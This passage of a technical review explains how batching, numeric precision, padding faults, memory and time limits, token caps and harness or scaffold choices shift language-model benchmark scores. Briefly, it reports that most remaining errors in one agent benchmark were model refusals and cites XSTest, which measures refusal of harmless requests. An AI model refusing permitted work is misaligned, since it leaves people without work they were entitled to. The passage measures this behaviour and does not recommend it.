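The size of the variation was also similar across all four models, across all four GPUs, and across four versions of Gemma 3 with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues therefore suggest that models differ in stability mainly because some models' answers involve more close choices or are longer. They did not compare outputs between GPUs, so their result does not mean that a researcher can switch GPUs and get the same text.

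Fu and colleagues found that variation grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues found that it shrank slightly. The results may not conflict, because the experiments measured different things. Yuan and colleagues compared GPU types and counts at a fixed batch size, while Fu and colleagues kept both the GPU and batch size fixed and changed the other questions in the batch, whose lengths presumably differed from run to run. Teams can't use either trend to determine which batch size is safest.

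Single examples are even harder to generalize from. Verma ran one prompt through Qwen3-8B by itself, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed prompts. Only the batch of 8 produced a different text, starting at token 58. When Verma later repeated the sweep five times, the model produced the same text every time. The first sweep shows that batch size can change a greedy answer, but not how often it does.

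### Does the effect need a long text?

In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) trained and tested 180 text classifiers, built on the older BERT and GPT-2 designs, for tasks such as labelling the sentiment of film reviews. Each classifier outputs a label after a single forward pass, much like a probe on a language model's activations. It generates no text, so a change in an early token cannot alter the tokens that follow.

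In fp32, changing only the batch shape changed no labels in 226,104 comparisons, and no probability moved by more than 0.00001. In bf16, the same change moved one probability by 56.7 percentage points. Labels changed mostly where the top two classes had been close. Classifiers that add up a score for every token of the text were the most susceptible, because the rounding errors add up too.

Kasa and colleagues also give a condition that rules out a changed label. Let *m* be the lead of the top class over the next one in probability, and let TV be half the sum of the absolute changes in all class probabilities. The label cannot change if

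m > 2 · TV.

The probability behind a label can change a lot even when the label stays the same. This doesn't affect accuracy, but it can change which messages a filter blocks if the filter acts only above a certain probability. A team that compares only labels would miss the change.

With one form of 8-bit quantization, the result for a text could depend on the other texts in its batch. The order of addition cannot explain this effect. It arose because the software used the values in the whole batch to set a single scale for rounding. In batches of 256 texts, swapping the other texts changed about 3.7% of labels for the most affected type of classifier. Using a fixed scale removed the effect.

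### Padding can change the input

The biggest effect of batching in the classifier study came from padding. Texts in a batch usually differ in length, so the software adds dummy tokens to the shorter ones to match the longest. An attention mask is meant to make the model ignore these tokens. Changing only the amount of padding changed about 10% of all labels, even in fp32, although it should have made no difference beyond rounding.

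All the changed labels came from the GPT-2 classifiers, where the software added padding on the left and numbered the positions from the start of the padded text. A text with 10 real tokens occupies positions 6 to 15 if the padded length is 16, but positions 22 to 31 if it is 32. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector, so a different padded length gives the model a different input. The effect disappeared when Kasa and colleagues numbered only the real tokens, in both training and use, and came back when they restored the old numbering.

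Most current language models avoid this problem because they use rotary positions, which encode the relative distances between tokens. Qwen3 is one of them, and left padding changed none of its labels in the same study. But newer models can have other padding faults. *Bug Report*, by the Hugging Face user atbolsh, describes one in Gemma 4, an open Google model that accepts images as well as text.

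The prompt had 282 tokens, including one image. With most amounts of left padding, the largest change in any logit was about 0.5, which is ordinary rounding noise for this model in bf16. With seven padding tokens, the largest change was 40. Without padding, "I" and "The" tied for the top logit at 27.25, so rounding could reasonably have decided between them. With seven padding tokens, the logit for "I" fell to 8.94 and the top token was a special marker for audio, although the prompt contained no audio.

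In a later update, atbolsh found that the fault occurred only when the total length of the padded prompt was one token more than a multiple of 32, such as 289 tokens. Prompts without images were unaffected at every length tested. The failure is easy to miss because the decoder removes the marker from the final text. When asked for one short sentence on the colors in the picture, the model wrote a full sentence without padding, but a bare list of colored rectangles when run in a batch. A researcher who saw only these two answers might well blame random variation.

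Google replied that it could reproduce the fault and had escalated it to an internal team. The discussion page records no fix. The fault was the same in versions 5.13.1 and 5.14.1 of Hugging Face's Transformers library. Releasebot's *transformers Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists version 5.22.0, from October 29, 2026, as the latest. Its notes mention no fix either, though a release between 5.14.1 and 5.22.0 may contain one. Users can check their own version by running the script in the bug report, which exits with an error when the fault occurs.

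### How to tell rounding from a fault

If a score changes with the batch size, a team can look for the cause by running the same items one at a time and in batches, once each in the original number format and in fp32. The team has to set the batch limit itself. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) explains that vLLM sizes its cache from the free GPU memory at start-up, so the batches can differ between runs even if the settings stay the same. Everything else should also stay the same, including the attention kernel, because Verma found that changing only that kernel altered 55% of Qwen3-8B's texts.

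The single-item runs must also be free of padding. The Gemma 4 fault occurs even at batch size 1 if the software pads the prompt, so a harness that pads every prompt to a fixed length could produce the same error in both runs. Other comparisons also commonly run one item at a time as a precaution. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) compares serving programs using a batch size of 1 throughout, so that batching cannot account for the differences between them.

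The team then compares the runs item by item.

| What to compare | If the cause is rounding | If the cause is a padding or mask fault |
|---|---|---|
| Logits for the same input tokens | Small changes, about 0.5 for Gemma 4 in bf16 | Changes can be far larger, such as 40 |
| Lead of the top token where the texts split | Close to zero | Any size |
| The same comparison in fp32 | The difference almost disappears | The difference usually remains |
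| Items that change | Scattered over the benchmark | Often alike, such as image prompts of certain lengths |
| Verdict flips | Similar numbers of losses and gains | Often mostly losses |

The last row follows from how rounding works. In the same number format, the single-item run and the batched run both contain rounding errors, and there is usually no reason for either to get more questions right. A fault that corrupts the input normally makes answers worse. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 verdicts change. If each change is equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the difference between the number of losses and the number of gains has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6. A result of 22 losses and 18 gains is therefore consistent with rounding, but 35 losses and 5 gains would be very hard to explain that way.

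The fp32 runs take more memory and time, but a first check needs to cover only the items whose verdicts changed. To find unstable items in advance, a team can start with the least certain predictions. In one test by Kasa and colleagues, recomputing the least certain 22% of predictions caught all 44 label changes due to reduced precision.

Agreement in fp32 does not completely rule out a fault, because changing the number format can make the software select a different attention kernel. A bug that exists only in the 16-bit kernel would then disappear along with the rounding differences. In that case, the size of the logit changes in the original format is better evidence. For Gemma 4, one amount of padding produced a logit change of 40, while neighboring amounts produced changes of about 0.5. That difference was enough to identify a fault without an fp32 run.

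## How do memory and time limits change the result?

A machine's memory can determine both the batch size and the number format of a run. Memory and time limits can also stop an answer or a program before it is finished, which can change a score far more than rounding does. In one test, a limit on answer length lowered a model's GSM8K score from 93% to almost zero.

### When memory sets the batch size

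With the "auto" setting, lm-evaluation-harness searches for the largest batch that fits on the device. According to EleutherAI's *Language Model Evaluation Harness*, the project's description of the software, a user can write "auto:4" to repeat the search four times during a run. This helps when the texts differ a lot in length, because a batch size chosen for long texts leaves memory unused once the texts get shorter. Repeating the search also means the batch size can change partway through a benchmark.

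The choice of GPU strongly affects how many texts fit in memory at once. The weights of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 16 GB in bf16, and its KV cache needs 131 kilobytes per token, or 268 megabytes for a text of 2,048 tokens. This leaves room for at most 29 such texts on a GPU with 24 GB and 238 on one with 80 GB. The real numbers are lower because other data also needs memory.

Oumi, an open-source toolkit that can run the harness, sets the batch size to "auto" whenever the user doesn't give one, so some users get this behavior without asking for it.

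Usually the consequence is a few extra verdict flips from rounding, but it can be much worse. *Batch Inference causes degraded performance*, by the Hugging Face user tanliboy, reports two runs of Gemma-2-9b-it, an open Google model, on the IFEval benchmark. Its 541 prompts contain instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. In the first run, the automatic search chose a batch size of 1, and the model followed all instructions in 66.4% of the prompts. In the second run, tanliboy set the batch size to 32, and the score was 4.6%.

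These percentages correspond to 359 and 25 prompts. If rounding had changed all 541 verdicts at random, the difference between gains and losses would have had a standard deviation of about 23, so the net loss of 334 prompts is probably due to a software fault. tanliboy suspects the model's sliding window, which limits some layers to the most recent tokens. The post does not establish this, and a padding fault like the later one in Gemma 4 would also fit the results, since a batch of one text needs no padding.

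The automatic setting gave the plausible score, probably because little memory was free. On a larger GPU, the same command might have selected a larger batch and produced the bad score.

### When the model or its cache does not fit

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 GB in a 16-bit format, which is more than an 80 GB GPU can hold. EleutherAI says the user can spread the weights over several GPUs, move some of them to ordinary memory or disk, or load the model in a 4-bit format, which reduces 140 GB to about 35 GB.

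Some ways of fitting a model into memory are safer than others. Placing whole layers on different GPUs did not change Cankaya's results, but splitting each layer between GPUs can. A 4-bit format replaces the weights with coarser approximations, so the second run effectively tests a slightly different model. Limited memory can also rule out the fp32 run that helps to tell rounding from a fault. An 8-billion-parameter model needs 32 GB for its weights in fp32, too much for a 24 GB card.

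Lowering the maximum text length also saves memory. If automatic batching runs out of memory in vLLM, EleutherAI suggests reducing this limit, for example from Mistral-7B-v0.1's default of about 32,000 tokens to 4,096. But the limit covers the prompt and the answer together, so at 4,096 tokens, a 3,500-token prompt leaves fewer than 600 for the answer.

The cache can outgrow the GPU's memory later even if everything fits at the start. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) notes that many long requests can exhaust the memory together even though each would fit alone. The server can't plan for this exactly because it doesn't know how long an answer will be. *Robust KV Cache Management for LLM Serving under Output Token Length Uncertainty* (Cheng, Do and Nguyen, 2026) explains that reserving too much memory for each request wastes capacity, while reserving too little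 forces the server to interrupt some requests and recompute them. *Oneiros* (2025) describes the same need for recomputation in vLLM.

Because of rounding, recomputation can affect the text in two ways. First, interrupting a request changes which other requests run together. *ProServe* (2025) notes that removing and reloading parts of the cache alters how the server forms batches. Second, the server originally processed the tokens it generated one at a time, but after an interruption it can process them all at once, as if they were part of the prompt. The rebuilt cache may therefore differ slightly from the first one.

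Both effects should change scores about as much as other changes to the batch do. The delay may matter more. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* found that existing systems leave a large share of requests stalled for minutes, which is a problem if the test has a time limit.

### Limits on answer length

Most harnesses also cap the number of tokens in a response. If the model reaches the cap before giving its final answer, the scorer normally marks the response wrong. Verma measured the effect by running Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding on all 1,319 GSM8K test questions and changing only the cap.

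| Cap (tokens) | Accuracy | Answers that reached the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

An accuracy of 0.08% is one correct answer. With a cap of 256, the model finished only 40.8% of its answers but got 51.55% of the questions right. So at least 10.75% of the questions were marked correct even though the cap cut the answer off, presumably because the model had already stated the result. The share of answers that reach the cap is a good warning sign, but it can overstate how many answers the cap made wrong.

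Reasoning models need a much higher token cap. When Verma turned on Qwen3-8B's thinking mode and kept the cap at 256 tokens, the model spent all of them on reasoning, and its accuracy was 8.4%. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that researchers often copy a cap that was large enough in an older test of a model that answered directly.

A low token cap can also distort comparisons. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tests a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on several benchmarks. The model's average accuracy was 62.4% with a cap of about 8,000 tokens and 31.9% with a cap of 2,048, which 93.3% of its answers reached. Two versions trained to reason more briefly used about 2,000 tokens per answer and scored 61.0% and 62.3%. Neither scored higher than the original model did with the higher cap, but both were about 30 points ahead of it with the lower one.

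Published scores don't all use the same token limit. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, list the settings that the developers of 21 open reasoning models used for AIME'24. Seventeen allowed 32,768 tokens, three allowed 3,000 or 3,072, and one did not state a limit.

Verma recommends using a separate sample of questions to choose the cap on answer length. Researchers would raise the cap until almost no answers reach it and the score stops improving, then report the cap, the answer lengths, the share of answers that reached the cap and the rules for stopping. By that standard, 512 tokens was nearly enough for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode, but other models or benchmarks may need a very different cap.

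### Guaranteed memory and the kill threshold

An agent benchmark also limits the computing resources an agent can use. In Terminal-Bench, the agent receives an instruction and carries it out using a command line in a container, an isolated environment with its own files and software. When the agent stops or runs out of time, a test program checks the result. Each task specifies the number of processor cores, the amount of memory and the time limit.

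The software that runs containers uses two memory settings for each container. The guaranteed allocation is the amount of memory it reserves for the container in advance. The kill threshold is the amount of memory use at which it stops the container, which is called an out-of-memory kill.

Suppose a task specifies 2 GB of memory, and the operator sets both the guaranteed amount and the threshold for killing the container to 2 GB. If an agent needs 1.6 GB most of the time but a compiler briefly pushes the total to 2.1 GB, the container will be killed. If the operator keeps the guarantee at 2 GB but raises the threshold to 6 GB, the container survives the same spike as long as the machine has memory to spare.

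Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 did not match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Anthropic's cluster treated each task's resource specification as both the amount guaranteed to a container and the limit above which the container was killed. The leaderboard's provider let containers exceed their allocation temporarily.

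Anthropic then ran the benchmark with six resource settings, from strict enforcement of the specification to no cap. The Claude model, harness and tasks stayed the same.

| Resource limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the specification | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | About 2 points higher, within noise (p = 0.40) |
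| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

A p-value of 0.40 means that, if the extra resources had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 40% of the time. The drop in errors from 5.8% to 2.1% is much clearer (p < 0.001). Anthropic explains that most of the agents that crashed under strict enforcement were not heading for a correct solution anyway, so preventing the crash rarely changed whether they passed. The data do not rule out a small improvement, and fewer crashes could plausibly account for a gain of one or two points.

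The pattern changes above three times the specification. Removing the cap entirely reduced errors by another 1.6 points but raised the success rate by almost 4 points. Even if every avoided error had become a success, that would leave more than 2 points of the increase unexplained. These must come from agents that had not crashed before and now succeeded because they could use more resources, for example to install large packages or run memory-intensive tests.

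On the task bn-fit-modify, the memory limit helps determine which language model does better. The agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on each other. Some language models start by installing the usual Python data science packages, including pandas, networkx and scikit-learn. This works with generous memory, but under a tight limit the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other language models write the mathematics themselves using only Python's standard library, which needs far less memory.

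Anthropic found an effect in the same direction in several of its own models, though the size varied. It also tested SWE-bench, in which agents fix bugs in existing software, on 227 problems with 10 attempts each. Scores rose steadily with memory, but were only 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. A smaller effect makes sense because SWE-bench tasks need fewer resources.

### Do all models gain equally from looser limits?

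Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) tested models from other companies in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*. They ran 13 closed models on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, five times with the official memory and time limits and five times without them. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Success rate with limits | Without limits | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
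| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | +11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | +9.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | +2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6% | 43.4% | +1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | +0.7 |

Gupta and colleagues summarize the gain from removing the limits as about 5 to 10 points, but across all 13 models it ranged from 0.7 to 11.9. GPT-5.2 was about one point behind Gemini 3 Flash with the limits and eight points ahead without them. Each score has a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±4 points, so the small gains could be due to chance, but GPT-5.2's is unlikely to be.

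Most of the improvement came from a handful of tasks that agents repeatedly failed to finish in time. Gupta and colleagues name five. A model that went from always failing those five to always passing them would raise its score by 5/89, or 5.6 percentage points. Because the team removed the memory and time limits together, the totals don't show how much each contributed.

### The clock as a source of noise

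Under a time limit, a model can write more tokens when it runs faster, whereas a cap of 8,000 tokens is the same on every machine. In five minutes, a model can write 15,000 tokens at 50 tokens per second, or 30,000 at 100. The speed depends on the provider's hardware and on how many other people are using the service. Anthropic noticed that success rates seemed to vary with the time of day, probably for this reason, but did not measure the effect.

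Other parts of the setup also affect how much time is left for the task. Gupta and colleagues saw in their logs that slow responses and repeated requests to the model reduced this time. When several tasks ran on one machine, they shared its network connection, so downloads took longer. In *Scientific Agents* (2026), each job had 35 minutes, but some jobs may have saved setup time because the cloud provider sometimes reused a container without removing the packages an earlier job had installed. The logs do not record which jobs shared a container.

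Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, found that more than half of the failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a corrected version of the benchmark, ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% to 68% depending on the harness. When they allowed up to 32 times the original time, few timeouts remained except with the smallest models. The longer limit also removed most of a 20-point difference between two harnesses running GPT-5.4, so the slower harness had scored lower mainly because it ran out of time.

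Terminal-Bench tests whatever the agent has left behind when it times out, so a timed-out attempt can still pass. Of the timed-out attempts that the benchmark graded in Buchanan and colleagues' data, 11.8% passed. *Scientific Agents* reports timeouts separately from token-limit stops, since combining them would exaggerate the effect of the token cap.

Teams also disagree on how to count attempts that the infrastructure ended. Gupta and colleagues count every one as a failure. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make programs run faster, excludes runs that the infrastructure interrupted but keeps those in which the agent itself ran out of memory. Buchanan and colleagues leave infrastructure errors, which made up about 27% of all attempts, out of their breakdown of failures. If 44 of 100 attempts pass and the infrastructure ends 27, the success rate is 44% when those 27 count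 as failures and 60% when they are excluded.

Fixed limits at least make it clear what an entrant has to do. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that the company OpenBlock Labs submitted a score that would have ranked first. The company had given every task 30 minutes, although most had a limit of 5. This lengthened the limit for 75 tasks, left 2 unchanged and shortened it for 3. The organizers removed the score, arguing that an agent may do better with more time. OpenBlock Labs resubmitted with the correct limits and still took first place, so the extra time had not decided the ranking in this case.

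### How Terminal-Bench 4.0 set its limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify a guaranteed allocation and a separate kill threshold for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental kills but narrow enough that scores at the two values differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a threshold of three times the specification met this condition. Until benchmarks standardize these settings, Anthropic suggests being skeptical of leaderboard differences under 3 points unless the configurations are known to match.

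Buchanan and colleagues used a simpler rule when they repaired the benchmark for version 2.1. Where a limit had caused failures, they restored the value closest to the task author's original proposal or allowed at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and its test program needed. This ensures that at least one correct solution fits, but a different correct solution could still exceed the limit.

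Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* (2026), by a contributor to the benchmark, explains why the organizers changed the limits again after version 3.0. Agents were failing some tasks because the limits were too low for the work, and reviewers noticed this only when they looked at runs across the whole benchmark. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team followed Anthropic's method with help from Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study. The team first ran the tasks with far more resources than they were likely to need, then chose limits on time, processor cores and memory that did not affect the final scores.

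Every task now has a time limit of eight hours, which the strongest models rarely or never reach. Most of the remaining errors are refusals by the model or answers that exceed the output token limit. Claude Sonnet 5 still had trouble with both time and tokens. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and the time it took varied widely. The team had not turned on a setting that allows up to 128,000 output tokens, so the lower limit may have caused some of Sonnet 5's errors.

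### What generous limits leave out

Generous limits make a score more repeatable because a slow connection or a brief rise in memory use is less likely to make a run fail. But they also make the score less sensitive to how efficiently an agent works. An agent that solves bn-fit-modify with a short program gets the same credit as one that installs several large packages, as long as both stay within the limits. The difference may matter to someone who has to pay for the machines or wait for the result.

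Anthropic's three-times threshold for version 2.0 prevented most accidental kills but still excluded the heaviest approaches, which were worth almost 4 points. The limits in version 4.0 are meant not to affect scores, which puts them closer to the uncapped setting. Terminal-Bench (2026) sets no time or resource limits for its Challenges, a separate set of large programming projects.

A practical objection to long time limits is the amount of computing time they can require. Version 4.0 has 66 tasks, so five attempts at each would take 2,640 container-hours per model if every attempt used its full eight hours, though most presumably end much earlier.

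A benchmark can still measure efficiency by reporting it separately from the success rate. Terminal-Bench 3.0 reports success rates of 34.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 33.8% for Claude Fable 5, and also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol cost about 40% less and used about half as many tokens. Buchanan and colleagues plot the share of tasks solved against the time and tokens allowed. In their data, GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.4 both eventually solved a large share of the tasks, but GLM 5.1 did so under much lower limits.

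A team can also estimate such a curve from one run with a long time limit by recording when each attempt finished. The score under a one-hour limit is then roughly the share of attempts that succeeded within an hour, plus a few that would have passed despite timing out. This works only if the agent isn't told its time limit. Terminal-Bench has given agents their time limit since version 3.0, and an agent with eight hours may plan its work differently from one with an hour.

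## How much does the harness change the score of a fixed model?

Changing the harness can move a model's score by more than 20 percentage points, even with the same benchmark and nominally the same settings. With agents, the success rate often changes by only a few points, but sometimes the change is large. The cost of solving a task can change much more than the success rate.

### Settings that differ between harnesses

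The table lists the main choices, with two reasonable options for each. The last four apply to agents.

| Setting | Two reasonable options |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | The bare question, or instructions followed by the question and its answer options |
| Solved examples | None, or five |
| Scoring rule | Compare the probabilities of the answer options, or let the model write an answer |
| Answer extraction | Take the first "yes" or "no" in the text, or the last |
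| Tools | A command line alone, or a command line with a search tool |
| Context management | Delete old messages, or summarize them |
| Retries | End the attempt after a malformed tool call, or let the model try again |
| Stopping rule | 40 turns, or 15 minutes |

Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) note in *SafetyRepro* that most benchmark papers don't specify several of the choices for question-and-answer tests. Each team then makes those choices itself, often by accepting its software package's defaults.

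### One question under five scoring rules

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "How long does swallowed chewing gum stay in the body?" Option A, "Seven years", is a popular myth, and option B, "Usually no more than a few days", is correct.

*Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) describes two common ways to score such a question. In cloze scoring, the harness appends each option to the question separately, so the model never sees the other option. The score of an option *a* is its log-probability, the sum of the logarithms of its token probabilities:

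ℓ(a) = Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens of a).

In lettered scoring, the prompt lists the options with their letters, and the harness compares the probabilities of the letters "A" and "B".

Cloze scoring sums the log-probabilities of an answer's tokens. Every extra token lowers the sum, which puts long answers at a disadvantage. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) explains that harnesses therefore usually divide the sum by the number of tokens or characters. Another version, which *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026) calls PMI, subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question, so that a phrase doesn't win just because it is common.

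Suppose "Seven years" has two tokens and a log-probability of −2.0 after the question and −9.0 without it. The correct answer has seven tokens and a log-probability of −6.3 after the question and −18.0 without it.

| Scoring rule | "Seven years" | "Usually no more than a few days" | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloze, sum | −2.0 | −6.3 | Wrong |
| Cloze, per token | −2.0 / 2 = −1.0 | −6.3 / 7 = −0.9 | Right |
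| Cloze, per character | −2.0 / 11 = −0.18 | −6.3 / 31 = −0.20 | Wrong |
| Cloze, PMI | −2.0 + 9.0 = 7.0 | −6.3 + 18.0 = 11.7 | Right |
| Lettered | 30% | 65% | Right |

The first three rows use the same logits, so two teams could have bit-identical model outputs and still disagree on whether the model got the question right.

Scoring generated text can give yet another result. If the model correctly answers "A few days at most", a script that takes the first capital A or B as the model's choice will wrongly record option A.

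Some scoring rules can't be used with every model. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026) scores open models by the probabilities they assign to the answer options, but scores closed models by their generated text because their probabilities aren't accessible. Part of any gap between the two groups may come from this difference in scoring.

### How often does the better model change?

Li and colleagues tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Yi-1.5-9B-Chat. They used the same 292 or 295 questions from each of five benchmarks related to alignment throughout.

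They combined four prompt templates, three numbers of solved examples (0, 3 and 5), three decoding settings (greedy, and sampling at temperatures 0.3 and 0.7) and two scoring rules (generated text and option probabilities). Option probabilities involve no sampling, so that rule needs only one decoding setting. Four of the benchmarks have 48 configurations each. The fifth, CrowS-Pairs, allows only option probabilities, so it has 12. The full grid has 3 × (4 × 48 + 12) = 612 cells, each with one score.

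For two models A and B, let N(A) be the number of configurations in which A scores higher and N(B) the number in which B does. With N configurations in total, the flip rate is

flip rate = min(N(A), N(B)) / N.

If A leads in 30 of 48 configurations, B leads in 16 and they tie in two, the flip rate is 16/48, or 33%. It is zero if one model never beats the other, and it cannot exceed 50%. For each benchmark, the table gives the flip rate of the least stable pair and how many of the six possible rankings of the three models occurred.

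| Benchmark | Subject | Configurations | Highest flip rate | Rankings that occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | 48 | 47.9% | 5 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 48 | 43.8% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | Implicit hate speech | 48 | 35.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | Refusal of harmless requests | 48 | 29.2% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social bias | 12 | 25.0% | 3 |

On XSTest, someone could get any of the six rankings of these models by choosing the right configuration. One of the six appeared only with sampling at temperature 0.7.

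A high flip rate doesn't necessarily mean the scores changed much, because it counts a lead of one question (0.3 points) the same as a lead of 20 points. Two equally good models could therefore have a rate near 50% through noise alone. But many of the changes here were large. Qwen's score on TruthfulQA ranged from 14.0% to 69.3%, and switching only the scoring rule moved it by up to 46.8 points.

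The ranking on TruthfulQA also changed by more than noise can explain. With the bare-question template, greedy decoding and no solved examples, scoring the generated text put Yi first, Mistral second and Qwen last. Adjacent models in this ranking were at least 15 points apart on each of three random subsets of the questions. Scoring by option probabilities put Mistral first, Qwen second and Yi last.

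Li and colleagues accept that the two scoring rules measure different things, so they also computed flip rates separately for each rule. When they scored option probabilities, the TruthfulQA ranking was the same in all 12 configurations. When they scored generated text, the highest flip rate was 36.1%, so the scoring rule accounts for only part of the original 47.9%. On ToxiGen and XSTest, scoring only generated text did not lower the rate.

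The models ran with 4-bit weights, but this probably isn't the main cause. Li and colleagues repeated 54 cells in bf16, and the score typically changed by 1.7 points, though in one cell it changed by 20.7. The ranking of the three models stayed the same in 17 of 18 comparisons.

Li and colleagues ran four of the configurations on larger versions of Qwen and Yi, with 32 and 34 billion parameters. On XSTest, the gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 34.6 to 6.8 points for Qwen and from 13.9 to 2.0 for Yi. On TruthfulQA, the gap grew for both models, reaching 63.1 points for Qwen.

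Bugs in a harness can change a score as much as deliberate choices can. An early version of Li and colleagues' harness shortened prompts of more than 2,048 tokens by cutting off the end. In prompts with several solved examples, this could remove the question. After the team fixed this and seven other bugs, one score changed by 51 points.

### The same settings in three packages

Li and colleagues also ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct through three existing packages: lm-evaluation-harness, Inspect and Stanford's HELM. They configured each one to use bf16, greedy decoding, no solved examples, 300 questions and seed 42.

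| Benchmark | lm-evaluation-harness | HELM | Inspect | Span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 46.0% | 61.7% | 67.7% | 21.7 points |
| BBQ | Not included | 91.0% | 68.3% | 22.7 points |

The shared settings don't cover how each package turns the model's probabilities into an answer. On TruthfulQA, lm-evaluation-harness compares the log-probabilities of the answer texts. HELM joins the question and answers into one text before ranking the candidates. Inspect compares the letters A to D and then looks up which letter is correct. The packages also wrap the question in different chat formatting.

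For this reason, Li and colleagues describe the gap as non-equivalent implementation. Averaging over repeated runs would reduce noise, but a difference in the scoring rule affects every run.

Each package draws its own 300 questions, so the three sets may differ despite the shared seed. If they are independent samples, the 21.7-point gap between 46.0% and 67.7% has a standard error of about 4 points, which makes it far too large for the choice of questions to explain. Li and colleagues could not say how much of the gap comes from the prompt, the chat formatting or the scoring rule, because separating them would require editing the task definitions inside all three packages.

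Reproducing a score therefore requires the settings, the name and version of the package, and preferably the exact prompts and the scoring code.

### Scaffolds for agents

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three open-source scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended set of command-line tasks. Each combination had one attempt of up to 15 minutes at each task. The last two columns show the tokens from all 50 attempts divided by the number of tasks solved.

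| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus | MiniMax M2.5 | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,000 | 37,000 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,000 | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,148,000 | 1,547,000 |

For each model, success rates differ by 0 to 8 points between harnesses. Even the 8-point gap is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 18 points. The paper's separate breakdown of outcomes lists slightly fewer solved tasks for four of the six combinations of harness and model, such as 17 instead of 19 for Goose with MiniMax.

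Token use differs by a factor of about 40, although the average number of turns is similar, at 18 to 27. Vats and Golev attribute most of the difference to longer messages in each turn, but also mention that the scaffolds count tokens differently. The difference in counting may be important. Goose's total for Qwen is only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little if each turn includes the instructions and all earlier messages, so its count may omit some repeated input.

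Harnesses with similar success rates can also behave differently. When Goose failed, it often stopped without committing to a solution. OpenHands-SDK more often submitted a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. On tasks that required writing a new program, OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 69% of attempts and the other two in 38%.

Some larger comparisons also found small effects. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three scaffolds on 642 software tasks. The task explained 32% of the variance in whether an attempt succeeded, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. For two of the models, only one of the six comparisons between scaffolds showed a significant difference, which was 1.7 points. But one of those models, Kimi K3, used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three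 models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings.

Other papers report much larger effects. On *SWE-Test* (2026), a benchmark for finding software vulnerabilities, Kimi-K2.6 scored 16.7% in its developer's scaffold and 3.7% in a neutral one, while Qwen3.7-Max scored 13.3% and 0%. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter connecting it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a full one.

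### Comparing scaffolds with a repeated run

A difference between two scaffolds means little if rerunning one of them changes the score by as much. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example using 15 retail tasks from τ-bench, in which an agent handles requests from a customer played by another language model. The benchmark comes with four scaffolds, and only the scaffold changed between runs. The table shows the share of tasks solved.

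| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| tool-calling | 0.733 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| few-shot | 0.733 | 0.533 | 0.600 |
| act | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.667 |
| react | 0.533 | 0.467 | 0.400 |

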